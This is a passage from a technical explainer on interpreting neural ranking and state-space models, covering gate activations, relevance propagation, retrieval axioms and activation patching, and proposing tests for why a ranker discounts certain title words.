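SSM-CGM, which forecasts blood glucose, discards the signs of these weights and rescales them into a distribution over past inputs. The result resembles attention weights but no longer shows whether a past input raised or lowered the forecast, or how large the total influence was.

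Ali and colleagues also point out the large number of such weights. A small vision model has 384 channels, each with several memory entries, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. They average over the channels to draw one map per layer, which carries the same risk as averaging gates over 32 cells. They report that the resulting explanations score about as well as those from transformers of similar size.

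In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) compared hidden attention with a version of relevance propagation. They scored each method by removing input features in order of importance and in reverse order, then measuring the difference between the effects on the output. A higher score is better, and random rankings score about zero.

| Method | Film reviews, 1.4 billion parameters | Film reviews, 2.8 billion parameters | Images |
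|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.106 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.626 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

Hidden attention performs clearly better than chance and better than the gradient methods here, but much worse than MambaLRP. The comparison comes from the group that designed MambaLRP.

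Their most important rule treats the decay, input and readout factors as constants, so relevance passes only through the content they multiply. This is the same choice as giving an LSTM's gates no credit. Without the rule, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews with a smaller model, and from 4.715 to 0.144 on images. The rule probably also shares the weakness that the moneybag game revealed, since a word that matters only by changing a later step would receive no credit.

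Mamba has a separate gate that multiplies the memory's output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues divide the relevance equally between this gate and the content, and found that this worked better than giving it all to one of them. Equal division had done badly in the LSTM tests, so the best way to divide relevance seems to depend on the architecture.

Mamba doesn't explicitly show which tokens (words or parts of words) it is attending to, so *LaTIM* (2025) breaks its computation down into contributions from one token to another. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) tested hidden attention on an artificial task with a known right answer, in which the model stores pairs of items and recalls one item when given the other. The trained models' hidden attention closely matched the ideal pattern. Their raw memory had no clear interpretation, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary revealed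 the stored pairs.

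## Why a ranking model might discount a synonym or a commercial word, and how to test it

Methods that measure a word's contribution to a score do not explain why training made that contribution large or small. Palangi and colleagues say the input gates attenuate unimportant information, but the gates could be low for different reasons at the three words they name in the hotel title. "Accommodation" is nearly a synonym of "hotels", while "discount" and "reservation" are commercial words added to the name of the thing sought.

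### Rival accounts of a low gate

The gate may close because the word repeats what the memory already holds. The gate also depends on the earlier words, so the network could learn to close it after "shanghai hotels". But the title later repeats "shanghai" and has "hotel" right after "accommodation". These words should be even more redundant, yet the group does not name either as suppressed. Redundancy is also unlikely to explain a low gate at "discount", since none of the six words before it concerns price.

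A second possibility is that the word rarely helped to identify the clicked title during training. Because the negatives were random titles, a word helped only if it was more common in the titles clicked for a kind of query than in titles generally. These made-up numbers show how that might work for hotel searches:

| Word | Share of all titles | Share of titles clicked for hotel searches | Ratio |
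|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 1% | 80% | 80 |
| accommodation | 0.5% | 30% | 60 |
| discount | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| and | 30% | 30% | 1 |

With these numbers, "and" is useless, "discount" is weak evidence for the right title, and "accommodation" is nearly as good as "hotel". This account therefore explains the discounting of commercial modifiers better than the discounting of the synonym. If the negatives had been other hotel pages, even "hotel" would have had a ratio close to 1.

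The gate may instead depend on the word's place in the title or on its letters. Web titles often put the name of the thing first and commercial words last, so the network could have learned to close its gates towards the end. It could also have learned to close them at the ending "-ation", which would suppress both "accommodation" and "reservation". "Discount" shares no trigrams with those words, so its suppression would need a separate explanation.

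Finally, the gates may be low at nearly every word, and the candidate values may determine what enters the memory. A low gate at "accommodation" would then not be a sign of discounting. The bathtub title, where all the gates seem to lie between 0.10 and 0.22, fits this explanation.

The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Reason for the low gate | Gates if the word comes first or stands alone | Effect of deleting the word for "hotels in shanghai" | Benefit to the title if the query contains the word |
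|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats earlier words | Open | Small, unless the words it repeats are also missing | Small, because the earlier words already match |
| It seldom identified the clicked title | Low | Small | Small, although the user asked for it |
| Its place in the title | Open, if the network favours early words | Small, but later words move up and their gates change | Small late in the title, larger early on |
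| Its letters | Low, as at other words with these letters | Small | Small |
| Gates are low everywhere | Low, as at most words | Possibly large | Possibly large |

Coming first and standing alone share a column because the first word's gates cannot depend on what follows.

The scores do differ. If "accommodation" is the whole title, its write determines the direction of the title's vector, and the cosine ignores the vector's length. So the title could score highly against the query "hotels" even if every gate were 0.10. A high score would show that the candidate carries the right meaning, but not that it matters in a longer title, where larger writes can outweigh its small one.

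More than one account can be true, and different cells may close for different reasons. An average over the 32 cells could hide this.

### Splitting the gate's input into parts

Anyone with the trained weights could narrow down the causes without deleting any words. The ranking model has no peepholes, so inverting the sigmoid gives

log(i(t) / (1 − i(t))) = b_i + W_i l(t) + U_i y(t−1)

The three terms on the right are the constant, the contribution of the word's letters and the contribution of the earlier words. They add up exactly, for every cell and every word. For a gate of 0.10 at "accommodation", the parts might be:

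| Part | Contribution | Gate with this part and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Letters of the word | −0.9 | 0.13 |
| Earlier words | −0.3 | 0.10 |

In this example, the gate is low mainly because of the constant and the letters, which would be evidence against redundancy as the explanation. If the gate were 0.40 without the earlier words and 0.10 with them, redundancy or position would be the better explanation.

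The contribution of the letters is a sum with one term per trigram, so a researcher could see whether the ending "-ation" or the beginning of "accommodation" lowers the gate. But this cannot separate the effect of spelling from what the network learned about the word in training, because the network distinguishes words only by their letters. Separating the two requires comparing words with similar letters and different meanings.

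### A query that asks for a discount

If a user searches for "discount hotels in shanghai", the title's input-gate activations at "discount" stay the same, even though the word now describes part of what the user wants.

The earlier two-cell example, with query vectors (1, 0) for the plain search and (0.8, 0.6) for this one, shows the conflict when the gate at "discount" varies:

| Input gate at "discount" | Score for "hotels in shanghai" | Score for "discount hotels in shanghai" |
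|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0.10 | 0.986 | 0.888 |
| 0.50 | 0.786 | 1.000 |

Training has to find one setting for both queries. Of the three gate values, 0 gives the highest average score if users want a discount in fewer than about 14% of searches, 0.10 is best between 14% and 64%, and 0.50 is best above that. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the real training loss compares titles instead of averaging scores. But they show that a low gate can be a compromise between users who want different things, and need not mean the word is useless.

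Palangi and colleagues estimate that about 10% of their test queries are transactional, meaning that the user wants to do something such as buy or book. The share is probably higher for hotel searches. If the training queries had a similar mix to the test queries, most of them did little to train the network to store "discount" or "reservation".

The query's network has its own weights and could make the problem worse by also suppressing "discount", which would leave the query vector close to (1, 0). The title with "discount" would then score 0.986 and a similar title without the word would score 1.000, so a user who asked for a discount would get the plain hotel page first.

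### Term weights in other rankers

Traditional search formulas weight each word by its inverse document frequency (IDF), so common words count less. In its simplest form, IDF is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a made-up collection of one million titles, "shanghai" might occur in 1,000, "discount" in 5,000 and "hotels" in 10,000. Their IDFs would be 6.9, 5.3 and 4.6.

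BM25 applies the IDF weight only to words in the query. For "hotels in shanghai", the word "discount" in a title adds nothing to the score and only makes the title longer. For "discount hotels in shanghai", it adds more than "hotels" does, because it is rarer. The title network of the 2015 model cannot adjust a word's weight to the query like this, so IDF is a poor analogy for its gates, even if they are lower at common words.

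Guo, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Relevance Matching Model for Ad-hoc Retrieval*, built an explicit gate for the importance of query words. Their model, DRMM, compares each query word with every word of the document and computes a matching score z for it. The document's score is

s = Σ_k a_k × z_k, where a_k = exp(w x_k) / Σ_j exp(w x_j)

Here a_k is the gate for query word k, and x_k is either the word's IDF or its word vector. The gates add up to 1. With IDF as the input, w is a single learned number. If w were 0.5, the gates for "discount hotels in shanghai" in the made-up collection would be 0.57 for "shanghai", 0.25 for "discount" and 0.18 for "hotels". The word "in" has no gate because the group removed very common words from the queries.

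Guo and colleagues measured this gate's contribution by replacing it with equal weights. Mean average precision, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, fell by 6.8% on a collection of news articles and by 3.5% on a collection of web pages. IDF also worked better than word vectors as the gate's input, scoring 0.279 against 0.268 on news and 0.113 against 0.111 on the web. Guo and colleagues suggest that word vectors may not contain enough information about importance. Alternatively, the 300 weights that word vectors require may have dominated training, since the matching network had only 155.

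DRMM's gate is easier to interpret than an LSTM's input gate because it is one number per query word, multiplies that word's matching score directly, and does not affect how the model processes later words. A low value for "discount" would mean that the model gives that word little weight. But as in an LSTM, the word's effect also depends on what the gate multiplies.

Boytsov and Kolter went further and made the whole last step of a ranker readable. In *Exploring Classic and Neural Lexical Translation Models for Information Retrieval* (Boytsov and Kolter, 2021), a network estimates T(q|d), roughly how well document word d stands for query word q. For a document of |D| words, the score is

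P(Q|D) = Π_q [ (1/|D|) × Σ_d T(q|d) ]

For the query word "hotels", suppose T is 0.9 for "hotels" in the hotel title, 0.6 for "hotel", 0.3 for "accommodation" and 0 for the other six words. The factor for "hotels" is then 1.8/9, or 0.200, and "accommodation" contributes a sixth of it. Without "accommodation", the factor falls to 1.5/8, or 0.188. Without "discount", it rises to 1.8/8, or 0.225. The synonym raises the factor because its T is above the title's average, while the commercial word lowers it by making the title longer.

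Boytsov and Kolter report that putting this layer on top of BERT reduces accuracy by almost nothing. But only the last step is transparent. BERT has already mixed information between words by then, so T for "accommodation" can depend on the surrounding words. In practice, the model also works with pieces of words.

The value of a commercial word should also depend on what people click. *DeepIntent* (Zhai, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes recurrent networks trained on click logs to match queries with advertisements, with an attention layer that weights words by their importance to the user's intent. Someone who clicks on an advertisement is more likely to be shopping than someone who clicks on an ordinary result, so training on advertisement clicks should give "discount" and "reservation" more weight. An experiment could train the 2015 model once on clicks on ordinary results and once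 on clicks on advertisements, then compare the gates at these words. More open gates in the advertising model would suggest that the low gates reflect the training clicks rather than the spelling or position of the words.

### Topic words and query words

A ranker's design also affects which words it uses. In *A Deep Investigation of Deep IR Models*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2017) compared a two-encoder model, ARC-I, with an interaction model, MatchPyramid, which starts from the similarity of every query word to every document word. Both are convolutional networks with a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response for each feature. They recorded the words where these responses occurred.

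For the query "sante fe new mexico", ARC-I selected words such as "national", "park" and "office", and none of the query's own words. To see whether this was typical, the researchers fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. They took the top 50 words from each of 50 topics, which gave 853 different words. These included about 80% of the 500 words that ARC-I selected most often, while only about 30% of the 500 were query words. Almost all the words that MatchPyramid selected came from the query.

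Two artificial tests of ARC-I and MatchPyramid used 10,000 queries each. In one, the relevant document contained a particular sequence of words that stood for a topic. In the other, relevance depended on how densely the query words occurred. ARC-I learned the topics but little about density, and MatchPyramid did the opposite.

The 2015 ranking model is also a two-encoder model, so these results suggest it should keep words that identify the topic. "Accommodation" and "reservation" both indicate travel, so a model that used them to identify the topic would not discount them. The evidence is indirect because ARC-I has no input gates and ranked poorly, with an NDCG@1 of 0.124 on a small news collection, compared with 0.563 for BM25.

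Pang's group also found a reason to discount synonyms. For a query containing "noradrenaline", the neural models ranked a document full of related medical words, such as "epinephrine" and "metabolism", above one that contained "noradrenaline" itself, because many weak matches outweighed an exact one. The group therefore recommends a larger gap between exact and approximate matches.

Giving "accommodation" less weight than "hotels" would have this effect when someone searches for "hotels in shanghai". If they search for "accommodation in shanghai" instead, "accommodation" is the exact match and "hotels" is the synonym, but the title's network cannot reverse the weights.

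### Tests of retrieval axioms

Researchers have turned expectations like these into retrieval axioms, rules that a good ranking formula should satisfy. Under one axiom, if two documents have the same length and the same total number of query words, the one with more of the rarer query words should score at least as high. Researchers can check a short formula such as BM25 against an axiom on paper, but not a network with millions of weights.

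Rennings, Moraes and Hauff, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models*, instead searched a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages for cases where an axiom applies. They had to relax the axioms because no pair of passages met the original conditions exactly. They then counted how often each model scored the passages in the order the axiom requires. The test for rare words had 4,497 cases, and random guessing would get about half right.

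They tested another axiom by joining two to four copies of a passage and checking that the score did not fall. They ran this test twice, once with repeated passages in the neural models' training data and once without.

| Model | Favours rare query words | Does not penalize repetition | The same, after training with repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 80% | – |
| Query likelihood | 94% | 68% | – |
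| DRMM | 76% | 5% | 12% |
| aNMM | 69% | 38% | 47% |
| MatchPyramid | 63% | 0% | 19% |
| Duet | 48% | 19% | 47% |

The first two models are traditional formulas and the other four are neural. The neural models follow the rule about rare words much less consistently, even though all of them can compare the query with the passage. A neural ranker may therefore not have learned to discount words according to how common they are, so this has to be tested. For the 2015 model, a first step would be to correlate each word's mean input-gate activation with its IDF.

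The repetition results are a reason to be cautious about the redundancy account. A model that handled redundant content well would not penalize a second copy of a passage, but three of the neural models did so in more than 80% of cases. Training with repeated passages helped, though none of the models passed even half of the tests.

Breaking an axiom is not always a fault, since aNMM ranked passages better than query likelihood even though it satisfied each of the four tested axioms in fewer cases. Across the six models, the correlation between ranking quality and average axiom score was 0.44, which is not significant with so few models.

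### Activation patching in a transformer ranker

Axiom tests measure only a model's scores, but Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, looked for the parts of a ranker that respond to one more occurrence of a query word. They studied TAS-B, a two-encoder transformer with six layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from some words to others.

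Their method, activation patching, needs two nearly identical documents. For the query "average snowfall nyc", one version of a passage ends with an added "snowfall" and the other with an added "a", which keeps the lengths equal. The researchers run the model on both versions and store its internal values. They then run the version with "a" again, but replace one internal value with the value from the "snowfall" version. The effect of this patch is

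effect = (patched score − score with "a") / (score with "snowfall" − score with "a")

An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it produced the full gain from the extra word. If the score is 100 with "a", 102 with "snowfall", and 101.5 with the patch, the effect is 0.75.

The researchers took the top 100 passages for each of about 6,800 queries and kept the 100 queries where the added word changed the scores most. Four of the 72 heads stood out, one in each of the first four layers. Patching these heads raised the score by at least as much as actually adding the word did, and switching them off made the ranking significantly worse. The heads mattered for the top tenth of passages for each query but had almost no effect in the bottom tenth, so they seem to strengthen existing signs of relevance.

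In the two earliest of these heads, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of the same word. By the last two layers, the information has moved to a marker token at the start of the text, and the model uses that token's vector for the score. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds the strongest effect at this marker in the last layer.

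The position of the extra word also mattered. When the researchers put it at the start instead of the end, it became the most important place to patch. With the word at the end, earlier occurrences had shared this role. In passages for five sample queries, the average score fell as the inserted word moved towards the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to favour opening words because its training texts began with titles. A similar bias could explain low input-gate activations late in a web title, although TAS-B is a very different network from an LSTM.

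van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original program had put the filler word "a" in the wrong place. With the filler in the right place, the added word itself became more important than the earlier occurrences, and only three of the four heads still stood out. When the extra word came first, patching these three heads lowered the score instead of raising it. Even the direction of a component's effect can therefore depend on where the word is.

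They also added the same query word repeatedly. A second added copy lowered the score in about 8% of the pairs, and an eleventh lowered it in about 39%. They excluded these cases before looking for the heads involved. In the remaining pairs, each further copy helped less, and beyond five copies only patching the other query words still had a positive effect.

This is the best evidence here that a two-encoder ranker can respond to redundancy, since the network treats a word differently when the text already contains it. But the experiments used exact copies, and documents with ten extra copies of a word are unlike anything in normal training data. A test of synonyms could add "accommodation" to pages with and without "hotels" and compare the gains.

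The method needs changes before it can be used on suppressed words. Chen and colleagues chose words with large effects to avoid words like "the". If a word changes the score by only 0.002, a stray change of 0.001 would count as an effect of 0.5. Van Marken and Petcu met this problem when they tried to replace query words with fillers. Only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen word, so most pairs were identical, and they dropped the experiment. The raw change in score would be a safer measure for "discount".

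### A test for the Shanghai title

The 2015 model is small enough to test completely, if someone has the trained weights or trains a new copy. The test should start from the published score of 0.9161, or the new copy's equivalent, and record every change as a plain difference from that score.

The first step is to delete "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", singly and in combination, and to delete "hotel", "in" and the second "shanghai" for comparison. If removing a suppressed word changes the score as much as removing "hotel" does, the low gate activations did not prevent that word from affecting the score. If the model discounts "accommodation" because it is redundant, deleting it should change the score little while "hotels" and "hotel" are present and much more once both are gone.

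To decide whether a change in score is small, the researcher could compare it with the typical score gap between neighbouring titles in the ranking, since the test set includes other titles for the same query.

Next, the researcher should hold the word's input gates at zero without changing the title. The difference between the resulting score and the score after deleting the word shows how much the word affects the score through later words and the output gates. "Reservation" is the last word, so it can only do so through the output gates.

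The researcher can then open the gates by giving each cell the value it has at "hotel". The accounts differ most clearly here:

- If "accommodation" is redundant, opening its gates mainly lengthens the title's vector, so the score should stay about the same.
- If the gates hold back content that is irrelevant to most hotel searches, opening them at "discount" should lower the score for "hotels in shanghai" and raise it for "discount hotels in shanghai".
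- If neither score changes and the cell states barely change either, the candidate is close to zero. The network then discounts the word through the candidate, and the gate makes little difference.

Reordering the title can help show whether the network discounts "accommodation" because it is redundant or because of its position. The nine words, with "shanghai" twice, have 181,440 different orders, few enough for a 32-cell network to process them all. In a third of them, 60,480, "accommodation" comes before both "hotels" and "hotel". The test should compare orders with "accommodation" in the same position. Redundancy is supported if the word's input gates are more open when no hotel word comes before it, and position is supported if the gates depend only on position, whatever the word. Many of these orders are unnatural, so the result should also hold in the few that could pass for real titles.

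Replacing words tests the role of spelling. "Lodging" means much the same as "accommodation" but shares no trigrams with it, while "vaccination" shares five and has nothing to do with hotels. Low gate activations at "vaccination" but not at "lodging" would suggest that the model is responding to spelling. Low activations only at "lodging" would suggest that it is responding to meaning, or to redundancy if the gates open when "lodging" comes first.

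The next test should score the same titles against "discount hotels in shanghai", "accommodation in shanghai" and "shanghai hotel reservation". The title vectors stay the same, so only the new queries need encoding. For each query, the effect of a word is the score of the full title minus the score without the word. If "discount" lowers the score for the plain query and raises it for the discount query, as in the two-cell example, the word affects the sentence vector despite its low input-gate activations. An effect near zero for both queries would mean that the model has discarded information that some users want.

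None of these changes can show why training produced these gate values. Testing whether the clicks are responsible requires retraining the model with different negatives, such as other Shanghai hotel pages. The word "hotel" would then no longer distinguish the clicked title from the rest, but "discount" would whenever the user had searched for a discount. If the gates at "discount" opened in several training runs with different starting weights, the random negatives would be a likely cause of the low values in the original picture.
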